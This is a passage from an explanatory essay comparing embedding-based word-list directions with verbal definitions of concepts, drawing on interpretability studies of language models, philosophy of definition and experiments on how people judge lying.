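These are averages over three embeddings. Classifiers were better at finding members, and the offset was slightly better at ranking them by typicality. The offset's lead over the linear classifier came entirely from GloVe (0.44 against 0.34). The offset was level with the linear classifier in one word2vec embedding and behind it in the other.

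The offset agreed better with the ratings than closeness to the mean did, so extreme members seem to be less of a problem in practice than one would expect from the geometry. A category's contrast with other things was apparently more useful than the location of its centre. However, none of the correlations is high, and a direction that separates members from non-members well can still rank the members badly.

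### Hierarchies

In a hierarchy, membership must also carry over from one level to the next. If a dog is a mammal and mammals are animals, a dog must also be an animal. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, describe a 2025 result that suggests how vectors could meet this requirement. In a language model's output-word vectors, the direction for a broad category is perpendicular to the directions that distinguish its subcategories. Moving a word's vector from mammals to birds therefore doesn't change its position along the animal direction.

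Sakata and colleagues studied the internal layers of four Llama and Qwen models, using hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each level of a hierarchy, they computed a linear map from an item's vector to its parent's, for example from Tokyo to Japan. Applying the map in reverse gave one direction per parent. They assigned each item to the parent whose direction had the largest inner product with the item's vector, so no threshold was necessary.

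On Llama 3.1 8B, this method found the right parent for 75% of items in branches it had not been trained on. Using the mean of each parent's items as its direction was right for only 40%. Replacing one parent direction with another inside the model made the new parent more likely than the old one in 56% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random directions.

Results were best when the map used about 150 to 250 dimensions. One map covers all the parents at its level, such as all countries, so a single category may need fewer. The directions differed between domains, and those from one domain rarely changed the model's answers in another.

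Separate directions for each level do not guarantee a consistent hierarchy. The method correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans but then assigned it to the fish. Changing one level did sometimes change the levels above it. When Sakata and colleagues changed the country of the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model also began to rank Northern Africa above Western Asia, and Africa above Asia. Among changes to places that should have altered all three levels, 30% succeeded for the country, 56% for the region and 63% for the continent.

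### Directions, subspaces and curves compared

A *subspace* is the flat region that one or more directions span, such as a line or a plane. *MAxBench* compares directions, subspaces and curved shapes by drawing random points from each and mixing them into a model's internal vectors. The model then answers ordinary questions, and another language model grades the answers. Exclusivity measures how much a shape's points make the model mention the concept. Completeness measures how varied those mentions are, so points for "animal" should not produce only mammals. Both scores run from 0 to 2, and the overall score also includes fluency and whether the answer follows the instruction.

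The six concepts were animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. These are average scores for the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B:

| Source of the points | Exclusive | Complete | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction (difference of means) | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.04 |
| Random cloud around the concept's mean | 1.12 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Subspace through the concept's mean | 1.64 | 1.53 | 1.59 |

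The single direction did worse mainly because its points often failed to evoke the concept. When they did, the results were nearly as varied as with the subspace. Much of this gap arises because the single direction's line runs through the origin, whereas the subspace runs through the average vector of the concept's examples. Subspaces that ran through the origin also scored lower, and varying the number of dimensions from 1 to 16 made little difference. A single direction may be enough for some of these categories if its line runs through the average vector. In the three larger models, the choice of directions also mattered, since the random cloud did much worse.

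For the days of the week, *MAxBench* also fitted a closed curve through the average vectors of the seven days. On Gemma-3-27B, the curve's overall score was 1.93, against 1.84 for the best subspace. The two were almost level on Qwen-3.5-4B (1.73 and 1.72), and the curve did worse on Llama-3.1-8B (1.71 and 1.81). A single direction from the difference of means scored at most 1.39 on any of the models. Representing the days therefore takes more than that direction, but the evidence that it takes a curve is mixed. Asking the model to mention a day scored 1.80 or more on these three models, better than every shape except the curve on Gemma-3-27B.

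Adding dimensions can make a representation of a concept more complete but less exclusive. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* measured this for voices in HuBERT, a speech model with 768 dimensions. Using a 40-dimensional subspace computed from 1,172 speakers, a classifier identified new speakers with 61% accuracy, but accuracy was still 40% when that subspace was removed. With 500 dimensions, accuracy was 77% using the subspace and 7% without it, so the subspace contained nearly all the information about who was speaking. But a classifier could also identify speech sounds from the 500-dimensional subspace 70% of the time, up from 11% with 40 dimensions.

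## Definitions in ordinary language and how they are tested

A word list defines a concept by example, but people who disagree about what a word means usually turn to a definition that explains it in other words. Philosophers and linguists test such a definition by looking for cases it wrongly includes or excludes.

### Extension and intension

The *extension* of a word is everything it applies to, and its *intension* is the condition a thing must meet for the word to apply to it. The extension of "bachelor" is all bachelors. Its intension, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is "man who has never been married". When a bachelor marries, he is no longer part of the extension, but the intension stays the same.

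Two expressions can apply to the same things (have the same extension) but differ in meaning (have different intensions). "The morning star" and "the evening star", for example, both refer to Venus. Similarly, if every animal with a heart also has kidneys and vice versa, "animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" apply to exactly the same animals. Defining one phrase by the other would still be a mistake, but showing this takes an imaginary counterexample, such as an animal with a heart and no kidneys. This is why philosophers often test definitions on invented cases.

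### Kinds of definition

A classical definition gives *necessary and sufficient conditions* for a term to apply. A condition is necessary if everything the term applies to meets it, and a set of conditions is sufficient if the term applies to everything that meets all of them. Being a plane figure and having three straight sides are each necessary for being a triangle, and together are sufficient.

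Another kind of definition points to examples. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that examples alone can always mislead. If someone points to two nuts and calls them "two", the learner may think "two" is the name of that group of nuts.

A *stipulative* definition assigns a word a meaning for a particular purpose, as when a contract states that "week" means five working days. Ordinary usage cannot refute such a definition, as it can a dictionary entry, which reports how people already use the word.

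The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term *explication* for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains, he judged the replacement by its similarity to the old concept, its exactness, its fruitfulness for further theory and its simplicity. These standards can conflict. The everyday concept of fish once included whales, and excluding them made the new concept less similar to the old one but more useful to biologists. Carnap also described how science often moves from a category such as "warm" to a comparison ("warmer than") and then to a number (a temperature of 25 degrees).

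Explication can also separate two concepts that share one word. Suppose that a medical test raises the probability of a rare disease from 1% to 20%. The result "confirms" the disease in the sense of adding support, but not in the sense of making it likely. Carnap gave each sense its own formula, where H is the hypothesis, E the evidence and t a chosen threshold:

adds support: P(H | E) > P(H)

makes likely: P(H | E) > t

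The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems exist only because ordinary words are ambiguous, so they disappear once the words are clearer. His reply is plausible for "confirms", where mixing two senses of the word leads to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. It is less convincing when someone wants to know what people mean by a word they already use, since an explication may deliberately depart from that meaning.

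### How a counterexample works

One tests a definition by looking for counterexamples. If a case meets all the conditions but competent speakers would not apply the word to it, the conditions are not sufficient and the definition is too broad. If speakers do apply the word to a case that fails a condition, that condition is not necessary and the definition is too narrow.

"Unmarried man" is too broad a definition of "bachelor" if speakers would not call a widower a bachelor. Changing it to "man who has never been married" excludes widowers but still includes the Pope, whom most people would hesitate to call a bachelor.

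One response is to add the condition that the man is free to marry, but then a soldier would stop being a bachelor on joining an army that forbids its recruits to marry. Another is to insist that the Pope is a bachelor, and that the word merely sounds odd because it usually suggests a man who might marry. A third is to say that the word applies only where men are expected to marry at a certain age, and that it doesn't fit people whose office exempts them from that expectation. The example doesn't show which response is right, but each can be tested on other cases.

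The best-known counterexamples in philosophy concern the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. On this definition, a person knows something if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they have good reason to believe it. Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) describes two cases that meet all three conditions but do not seem to be knowledge.

In one of them, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good evidence for it. But he doesn't know it, because the coins that make it true are the ones in his own pocket, which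 he hasn't counted.

Gettier's argument depends on two assumptions, which he stated in advance. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is about Jones. The second is that justification carries over when someone deduces one belief from another. A defender of the definition could reject the first assumption and require evidence that guarantees truth, but then hardly anyone would know anything from being told it, and those counterexamples are worse than Gettier's.

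A more promising repair adds a fourth condition, that the belief must not depend on reasoning from something false. This excludes Smith's belief, which he inferred from the false belief that Jones would get the job. But suppose a driver in a district full of painted barn fronts happens to look at the only real barn and thinks, "That's a barn." Many philosophers deny that the driver knows this, even though the driver has not reasoned from anything false. Because competent people disagree about this case, it is weak evidence against the definition.

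A failed definition is still informative. Gettier's cases are compatible with truth, belief and justification all being necessary for knowledge, but they show that something must also connect the justification to the truth. A repaired definition can be uninformative, however. "Justified true belief that is not true by luck" handles Smith's case only if one can say what counts as luck without already understanding knowledge.

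Philosophers have revised definitions of lying in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* quotes a dictionary definition, "to make a false statement with the intention to deceive", and calls it too narrow, because a person can lie by saying something that unexpectedly turns out to be true, and too broad, because it covers a false remark meant only for an eavesdropper. The most widely accepted replacement requires that the speaker doesn't believe the statement and intends someone else to believe it. Some philosophers object that this is still too narrow because it excludes bald-faced lies, which the speaker knows will deceive nobody.

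### Family resemblance and typicality

Wittgenstein questioned whether the members of a category need to have anything in common. Chess, patience, football and throwing a ball against a wall are all games, but some have no winner, some have no opponent and some require little skill. He compared their similarities to those among family members, some of whom share a nose and others a way of walking. If he was right, people looking for a condition that all games meet will fail, however many times they revise their definition.

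In 1978 the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game, roughly, as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer, for example, could carry the ball to the hole but agrees to use a club. The definition may not cover every game, but it shows that failing to see a common feature of games is weak evidence that none exists, especially if the feature is an attitude of the players rather than something visible.

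Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, measured family resemblance using items that people had rated as more or less typical of a category. They asked other people to list each item's attributes, weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, and added up the weights to score each item. If people listed "flies" for 18 of 20 birds, "sings" for 12 and "swims" for 4, a bird that flies and sings would score 30, and one that only swims would score 4. Items with high scores tended to have high typicality ratings.

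Rosch and Mervis also made up categories with arbitrary features, to rule out the possibility that robins seem typical merely because people see them often. People had never seen the made-up items before, but they still found an item more typical when it shared more features with the others in its category.

Typicality differs from membership, however. *What some concepts might not be*, a later reply to Rosch, reports typicality ratings for concepts with exact definitions. People rated 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, though everyone agrees that both are odd. Graded ratings therefore don't show that a concept lacks a definition.

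Asking people directly what belongs to a category gives better evidence for vague boundaries. In *Natural categories*, 30 Princeton students judged category membership in more than one session. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about bookends and often changed their answers about them between sessions.

This is a problem for a definition that clearly includes or excludes bookends, but defining furniture as "movable objects that equip a room for living in" leaves their status vague. A definition of an ordinary word should arguably be vague in the same places as the word.

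### Eight stories about lying

In most lies, the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive, so ordinary examples cannot show which of these elements matters. The linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay (1981) separated the elements by writing eight stories, one for each combination of elements present or absent. Ahmad Adha reprints the stories and their scores in a dissertation that compares judgements of lying in several languages.

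After each story, respondents chose "a lie", "not a lie" or "I can't say". They also marked whether they were very, fairly or not too sure that most others would agree. Coleman and Kay combined the answers into a scale from 1 (very sure it was not a lie) to 7 (very sure it was), with 4 for "I can't say". They included 67 of their 71 respondents, all speakers of American English.

| Story | False | Believed false | Meant to deceive | Mean score |
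|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moe ate the cake and denies it | yes | yes | yes | 6.96 |
| Katerina claims to be sick to avoid a test, and turns out to have measles | no | yes | yes | 5.16 |
| Schmallowitz politely calls a dismal party terrific | yes | yes | no | 4.70 |
| Superfan calls in sick on the day of a game, and really has food poisoning | no | yes | no | 4.61 |
| Pigfat, on his way to play pool, tells his mother he is going by the candy store, not knowing that it has moved | yes | no | yes | 3.66 |
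| Mary, asked if she has seen her ex-boyfriend, says truthfully that he has been ill, but hides that they had a date | no | no | yes | 3.48 |
| A nurse mixes up two charts and names the wrong operation | yes | no | no | 2.97 |
| John says truthfully that H.R. stepped on the golf ball | no | no | no | 1.06 |

In 19 pairs of stories, one story contains every element of the other and at least one more. hellog〜英語史ブログ's *「嘘」のプロトタイプ意味論* (2016), a Japanese blog post on the study, quotes Coleman and Kay's conclusion that the fuller story scored higher in all 19 comparisons, 18 of them significant at the .01 level. The speaker's belief mattered most, followed by the intention to deceive and then by actual falsity. In the table, stories with the belief element scored an average of 2.6 points higher than stories without it, compared with differences of 1.5 for intention and 1.0 for falsity.

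Coleman and Kay concluded that "lie" has a *prototype*, a best example with all three elements, and that other cases are lies to the degree that they resemble it. On this view, none of the three elements is necessary.

The stories are also a good test of definitions. The dictionary definition requires falsity and an intention to deceive, so it counts Moe and Pigfat as liars but not Katerina. Respondents leaned toward saying that Katerina was a liar and Pigfat was not. The replacement definition, which requires disbelief and an intention to be believed, selects Moe and Katerina, who have the highest scores. However, it excludes Schmallowitz and Superfan, whose scores are only slightly lower than Katerina's, so the results don't support a sharp line between her and them.

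The scores may not measure degrees of lying, since respondents could only classify each story and estimate how many others would agree. A middling average can also come from people who confidently disagree. When Adha repeated the study in Indonesia, the nurse's story had a mean of 4.59, but respondents did not share an impression of a partial lie. Fifty-four people called her statement a lie, 38 said it was not, and only 10 could not say. The most common score was 7.

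Each combination of elements also had only one story, so other details of the story could explain differences in how people judged it. Some of Coleman and Kay's respondents commented on Pigfat's relationship to his mother, and others on how serious Mary's new relationship was. Using several stories for each combination would show whether the elements caused the differences. Readers may also disagree about which elements are present. Coleman and Kay coded Superfan as not intending to deceive, but a Hungarian respondent thought he did.

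*The definition of lie* (Sweetser, 1987) traces the difficulties to cultural models of how people exchange information. In the simplest model, people speak in order to inform others and have good grounds for what they say. A speaker who says something false would then normally disbelieve it and would mislead the listener by saying it. On this account, "lie" can have a short definition, much as "bachelor" can, if the background it assumes is described separately. The hard cases arise where the model doesn't apply. Schmallowitz, for example, was being polite and not trying to inform anyone.

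### When people's judgements differ

The method of counterexamples depends on competent speakers agreeing about the cases. *Indonesians do not believe in lying* (Adha, 2020) tested an adapted version of the eight stories on 120 Indonesian speakers and analysed the answers of 102. The dissertation also gives results for other languages, including Mandarin Chinese. For each element, the difference between the average scores with and without it can be calculated from these results.

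| Element | American English | Indonesian | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed false | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Meant to deceive | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| False | 1.0 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

Indonesian and Mandarin speakers gave most weight to actual falsity. The nurse's honest mistake scored 5.44 in Mandarin, above Schmallowitz's flattery at 4.42, while Superfan scored only 1.63 in Indonesian. Speakers of Arabic, Hungarian, Spanish and Russian gave most weight to belief, as the Americans did. A philosopher who relies only on English-speaking colleagues' judgements may therefore be describing a concept that is less universal than it seems.

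One reply is that the groups were judging different words. Adha reports Sakaba's argument that the Japanese *uso*, the usual translation of "lie", means that something is not true and need not imply that anyone did wrong. If so, a Japanese speaker who applies *uso* to an honest mistake isn't disagreeing with an American who refuses to call it a lie. This defends the definition of the English word, but it also means the definition may not apply to the word's translations.

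Differences can also come from how researchers ask the question. Adha recounts an experiment by Angelo Turri and John Turri (2015) in which federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. He thinks she is at her brother's house, so to mislead them he says she is at the grocery store, where she in fact is. When people could answer either that Jacob tried to lie and did, or that he tried but "only thinks he lied", about 10% said he lied.

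Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann (2016) added a few words to each answer to make clear that Jacob could have lied even though his statement turned out to be true. With this wording, 81% of people said that he lied. The figure was 58% when the researchers first drew people's attention to the statement's truth. The original result was therefore poor evidence that a statement must be false to be a lie, although the drop to 58% suggests that truth still matters to some people.

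Researchers can also use surveys to correct philosophers. In *Can a Question Be a Lie?*, Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues found that ordinary speakers think a question can be a lie when it takes something false for granted, as when an only child asks "Has my brother arrived?" to make others believe the child has a brother. Andreas Stokke had argued that a question can mislead but cannot be a lie. Cooney found that people were less inclined to call such deceptions lies when the false assumption was weaker, and that their ratings formed a continuous scale.

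How much surveys matter depends on what the definition is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between asking how people use the word "virtue" and asking about an ideal that is partly independent of their usage. Surveys are direct evidence of how people use the word. If they conflict with a philosopher's account of the ideal, the philosopher may reply that most people are mistaken, but then needs a reason other than the judgements of a few colleagues.

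### Whether independent people apply it alike

Courts and research teams often need a definition that different people can apply in the same way. A practical test is to give several people the definition and a set of new cases, have them classify the cases independently, and measure how often they agree.

Plain agreement can be misleading when most cases are easy. Suppose that two people read 100 messages and use a written definition to decide which are threats. They both say yes to 10 and no to 80, and each says yes to five that the other rejects. They agree on 90%, but each said yes to 15% of the messages, so they would agree on 74.5% by chance (0.15² + 0.85²). A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

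κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between labelers, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The messages they disagree on are usually more useful than the score for improving the definition. If the disputes are all about jokes, the definition needs a sentence on how to label them. The team should then test the revised definition on messages that nobody used in writing it.

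People can agree on how to apply a definition even if it is wrong. Two people could apply the dictionary definition of lying to the eight stories, agree on every one, and both call Pigfat a liar, although most of the American respondents' scores indicated that he wasn't lying. They would also agree more easily if the definition ignored everything that is hard to judge, such as what the speaker believed.

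In law too, a definition that people apply consistently may not match a word's ordinary meaning. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but people may disagree about a bicycle or a toy car. Defining "vehicle" as anything with an engine would settle most disputes, but it would allow a horse-drawn carriage into the park and ban a motorised wheelchair. A court that wants the ordinary meaning would have to reject this definition, however consistently people applied it.

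## Word lists and verbal definitions put to the same tests

A word list defines a concept by example. Contrasting tiger, wolf and shark with rabbit, hamster and sparrow explains danger the way pointing at dogs explains "dog". We can therefore test a list as we would a verbal definition, by looking for cases it gets wrong and checking whether different people get the same answers from it.

### The underdetermination argument

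The main objection to defining a concept by examples is that they leave open which concept is meant. Applied to directions, the argument has three premises:

1. Any finite list of examples fits many different concepts.
2. The geometry of the embedding determines which of these concepts the direction represents.
3. That geometry comes from how people use words in the training text, not from what the author of the list had in mind.

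If these premises are true, a direction can represent the wrong concept even when every word on its list is a good example of the intended one.

In 1960, the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine raised the problem that many concepts can fit the same examples. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) illustrates it with a child who hears an adult call Max, a passing Dalmatian, a "dog". The word could mean all dogs, all mammals, all spotted things, Max alone, or all dogs except Labradors. It could even mean things that are dogs if first seen before next Monday and cats if first seen later. Hearing a terrier called a "dog" would rule out Max alone and spotted things, but no number of examples seen before next Monday would rule out the last meaning.

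Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" has the same structure. An emerald is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds examined later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) concludes that learning from examples requires distinguishing predicates that one may project onto new cases from those that one may not.

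A word list that labels 20 words from a vocabulary of 100,000 leaves 99,980 unlabelled. This allows 2^99,980 alternatives, one for each way of dividing the unlabelled words into members and non-members. Labelling one more word only halves that number.

An embedding rules out most of these divisions, because a direction with a threshold can only divide words by a flat boundary. In 300 dimensions, flat boundaries can divide 100,000 points in about 10^886 ways, out of 10^30,103 possible ways. Labeling twenty words leaves about 10^880 of those divisions on average. The formula for the direction and the positions of the word vectors determine which of them is used.

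Every learner needs some preference among concepts, so relying on the geometry in this way is not a defect in itself. Xu and Tenenbaum consider a learner who starts out thinking that every possible set of objects is equally likely to be a word's meaning. In their model, this learner's best guess is always the set containing only the examples, so the learner never applies the word to anything new. The important question is whether an embedding's geometry favours the same concepts as people do.

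Someone who accepts the strong reading of the distributional hypothesis, that a word's pattern of use is its meaning, could object to the third premise because a geometry learned from use could not then misrepresent meaning. But this does not settle which pattern a word list picks out. Danger and size are both patterns of use, and the earlier list of six animals mixed them.

Underdetermination is a reason to test a direction, because the direction may miss the intended concept. But we can't infer from underdetermination how often directions fail. Grand and colleagues' gender direction, for example, correlated at 0.94 with people's ratings of first names.

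### How people generalise from a few examples

Xu and Tenenbaum explain people's guesses by combining a prior preference for natural categories with what they call the size principle. If someone picks *n* examples X at random from a concept h, the probability of getting those examples is

P(X | h) = (1 / size of h)ⁿ

provided that they all belong to h. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, illustrate this with a game in which a computer program produces whole numbers up to 100 according to a hidden rule. Suppose that it produces 2, 16 and 4. There are 50 even numbers in the range but only seven powers of two. The number 2 alone favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 50/7, or about 7 to 1, and all three numbers together favour it by about 364 to 1. Nothing contradicts "even numbers", but it would be a suspicious coincidence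 if a program that produces any even number had happened to produce three powers of two.

In Xu and Tenenbaum's first experiment, 22 students learned invented words such as "fep" from photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles, then chose the other feps from 24 pictures. After seeing one Dalmatian (or its equivalent, such as a green pepper), they applied the word to 76% of the other dogs and 9% of the other animals. The figures were 16% and 1% after three Dalmatians, and 91% and 87% after three different kinds of animal.

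Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 experiments with 50 participants each and found that the narrowing after three similar examples depends on the order of the trials. This contradicts an earlier claim, by a group led by John Spencer, that the narrowing occurs only when people see the examples at the same time. When people saw the single example first, the effect was large, between 1.1 and 1.4 standard deviations. When they saw the three examples first, it disappeared or reversed. Lewis and Frank suggest that people who had already seen three Dalmatians still had them in mind when they later saw only one.

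A direction built from the mean of a one-sided list loses much of the information people use here. The mean of three nearly identical vectors is almost the same as any one of them, and a narrow set can have the same mean as a varied one, just as 4, 5 and 6 have the same mean as 0, 5 and 10.

Vera (2026), in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, tested this on Lewis and Frank's data, using vectors for the pictures instead of words, and measured how far each picture lay from the mean of the examples. After three examples of one narrow kind, such as three Dalmatians, adults applied the word to 1.1% of the pictures that shared only the broad category, such as other animals. After three varied examples, they applied it to 77.5%. Yet the average distance of these pictures from the mean hardly differed: it was 0.892 after the narrow examples and 0.845 after the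 varied ones.

Vera also looked for a single distance threshold that would reproduce this change and found none in any of eight trained image models. The best threshold raised acceptance by 67 percentage points, compared with 76 for the adults. A mean with a well-chosen threshold can come fairly close to people's overall behaviour, at least in this exploratory comparison. But two artificial learners that accepted the same number of pictures sometimes accepted different ones, so matching totals do not show that two concepts have the same boundary.

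### "Lie" as a definition and as a word list

Lying, for example, might be defined as "to state something one believes to be false, intending someone else to believe it". A word list for the same concept might consist of the pairs lie–truth, falsehood–fact, insincere–sincere and deceptive–candid.

People apply the definition to situations described to them, and use the direction to score words, or whole sentences if a language model supplies their vectors. To compare the two, suppose an embedding had only three coordinates, each 0 or 1, that record whether a statement is false, whether the speaker believes it is false, and whether the speaker means to deceive. Real embeddings have no such labelled coordinates, so all the scores below are illustrative.

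In this space, "lie" and "truth" differ in all three coordinates, so their offset is (1, 1, 1). The offset is (1, 0, 0) for falsehood–fact, (0, 1, 0) for insincere–sincere, and (0, 0, 1) for deceptive–candid, since a true statement can be deceptive. The mean of these four offsets is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the inner product with this mean is half the number of elements present. Replacing falsehood–fact with dishonest–honest, whose offset is (0, 1, 1), changes the mean to (0.25, 0.75, 0.75).

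| Situation | Definition | Score with falsehood–fact | Score with dishonest–honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lie | lie | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| True statement the speaker believes false, meant to deceive | lie | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Polite untruth, not meant to deceive | not a lie | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Misleading truth | not a lie | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Honest mistake | not a lie | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With falsehood–fact on the list, no threshold can count the true statement as a lie without also counting the polite untruth as one. If dishonest–honest is used instead, any threshold between 1.00 and 1.50 matches the definition in every row. A direction can therefore match a definition perfectly if the space contains the right distinctions. But choosing the better pair required knowing that a lie need not be false, which is the kind of knowledge the definition states.

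In all three columns, the disbelieved truth is more of a lie than the misleading truth or the honest mistake, as it was for Coleman and Kay's American respondents. The definition separates politeness from lying more sharply than the respondents did.

In a real embedding, other differences would also affect the scores. "Lie" also means to recline, and "truth" is common in religious and legal writing. A sentence's vector also depends on its topic, so the hospital setting might affect the score of a story about a nurse who mixes up two charts. A fair test would need many stories for each combination of elements, with topics balanced across the combinations.

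### Errors, thresholds and combinations

A counterexample to a definition usually shows which part is wrong. If a definition of lying requires the speaker to intend to be believed, for example, it leaves out bald-faced lies, and the fault is in that requirement. It is harder to tell why a word is misplaced on a direction. If "elephant" scores as more dangerous than "viper", the cause could be size, word frequency or a second sense of a word in the list, and it takes more test cases to find out which.

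Correcting the error is also less direct. One can change a single condition in a definition and work out which cases it affects, although the change may cause new errors, as when the condition "free to marry" stops a soldier from being a bachelor. In a list of *n* pairs, adding a pair with offset *o* changes the mean offset *d* to

d + (o − d) / (n + 1)

Adding a tenth pair to a list of nine moves the direction's vector only a tenth of the way toward the new pair's offset and slightly changes the scores of almost all words. That change may be too small to correct the misplaced word but large enough to reorder other words.

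The definition of lying gives a yes or no in clear cases, though a word such as "intending" leaves others vague. A direction only ranks cases, so someone has to choose a threshold from labelled examples or by judgement. The ranking can show that one animal is more dangerous than another, whereas the definition "likely to injure people" does not rank animals until someone estimates the likelihoods.

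Negation also needs a threshold. "Not a lie" covers true statements, but also questions, jokes and silence. Reversing the lie–truth direction gives a scale on which the most candid statements rank highest and a question may fall anywhere, so it does not represent "not a lie".

Verbal definitions combine concepts with words such as "and", "or" and "unless". Adding two directions is a poor substitute for "and", because a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. If one statement scores 0.2 for lying and 1.5 for harm, and another scores 0.8 for both, the first has the higher total (1.7 against 1.6), but the second is the better example of a harmful lie.

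A threshold on a weighted sum cannot express some combinations of conditions, such as a rule that applies when exactly one of two conditions is met. If the conditions have weights a and b and the threshold is t, the rule requires a > t, b > t, 0 ≤ t and a + b ≤ t. The first three imply that a + b is greater than t, which contradicts the fourth. One can still give each condition its own direction and threshold, then combine the results with a written rule.

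### Unfamiliar cases

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has studied how concepts should extend to new circumstances. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of "mass", which physicists had to extend when they learned that the world follows special relativity.

In *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?*, Armstrong contrasts a definition by examples with what he calls a distinction, a test that separates members from non-members in a particular environment. Suppose the only dogs someone has seen are small and black, and nothing else in their environment is both. "Small and black" is then a perfect distinction. When this person later meets white poodles and black rocks, the examples extend naturally to the poodles, but the distinction excludes the poodles and includes the rocks.

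Let E be the things one expects to meet, S the examples, and S(E) the natural category in E that contains them. A distinction gives 1 for the members of S(E) and 0 for everything else in E. When the environment grows to E′, the category becomes S(E′), but the old distinction applied to E′ may pick out something quite different.

A direction with a threshold fits Armstrong's description of a distinction. It may perfectly separate the dangerous animals on a list from the safe ones and still misclassify animals, machines or diseases unlike those on the list. An embedding that gives each word one vector also has no vector for a word coined after its training, whereas people can apply a definition to a new thing as soon as someone describes it.

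But Armstrong does not claim that verbal definitions always extend better. The story goes that Plato defined humans as featherless bipeds, Diogenes plucked a chicken and presented it as Plato's man, and Plato then added "with broad flat nails". According to Armstrong, both versions were only distinctions, and Plato could reject the chicken at once because he already understood "human" from examples.

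The weak point of the account is Armstrong's assumption that there is one natural extension. He notes that there could be many candidates, which is the underdetermination problem again. He also points out that the extension someone reaches can depend on the order of their experiences. Someone who knows only small black dogs and then meets wolves and Saint Bernards might count them all as dogs, and later extend the category to all dogs and wolves. Someone who met every kind of animal at once would more likely arrive at the usual category of dogs.

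Knowledge of other things provides part of the remedy. A person who has never seen a dog can recognise it as an animal and infer that it changes posture and looks different from behind. A commenter on Armstrong's post adds that pointing at a dog also suggests the things around it are not dogs. The second pole of a word list makes this kind of information explicit.

### Agreement, exactness and precision

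Using the same word list, embedding and formula gives the same scores, while people who apply the same definition may disagree. But when researchers choose their own lists, as with the six lists for "female", their results can differ as much as people's judgements do.

People's own definitions differ too. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, asked 125 people to define nine concepts, such as plant, jacket and chess, in 100 to 150 characters each. A language model turned each definition into a vector. The average cosine between two people's definitions of the same concept ranged from 0.57 for "plant" to 0.69 for "jacket", compared with 0.33 between definitions of "rose" and definitions of "jacket". Some of the variation may come from wording rather than meaning, especially since about four fifths of the participants were not native speakers of English.

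The agreement between two calculations shows *numerical exactness*, meaning that the result is a definite number anyone can reproduce. *Conceptual precision* is a different quality, the ability to separate a concept from its neighbours. In the invented example, a misleading truth and an honest mistake both score exactly 0.50 on the list with falsehood–fact, and more decimal places would not separate them. The condition "believes to be false" contains no numbers, but it separates lying from both.

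A score of 0.4472 gives a vector's position along a line, but it doesn't show whether the line represents lying, dishonesty or something that people often mention along with them. Because the score looks more careful than a sentence, it is easy to mistake its precision for accuracy.

### The case for directions

The underdetermination argument also applies to definitions, because they use words that they do not define. The definition of lying uses "state", "believe" and "intend". Defining these takes more words, and at some point people have to rely on meanings they learned from examples. Those examples were also finite, so two people could agree on the definition and still understand "intend" differently.

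This weakens the contrast but does not remove it. A definition arranges familiar words into a structure, so "believes something false" and "believes something to be false" describe different situations. A speaker who believes something false may be mistaken, but one who believes a statement to be false and asserts it anyway may be lying. A word list has no structure beyond its poles and pairs.

People also use many concepts that they cannot define. As Armstrong notes, children often get a good grasp of "dog" from real and filmed examples alone, and they keep it as adults. Most people could name ten cosy rooms more easily than they could say what makes a room cosy. For such concepts, a good set of examples may fit people's usage better than a bad definition does.

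A program can also use a computed direction to score 100,000 words in moments, and can repeat the calculation on texts from another decade. People would be slow to apply a definition to that many words, and researchers cannot ask people from the 1850s to judge the words of their own time.

These advantages are greatest for concepts that come in degrees and that many single words express, such as size, wealth or pleasantness. They matter less for lying, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believed.

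### Translating between dictionaries and embeddings

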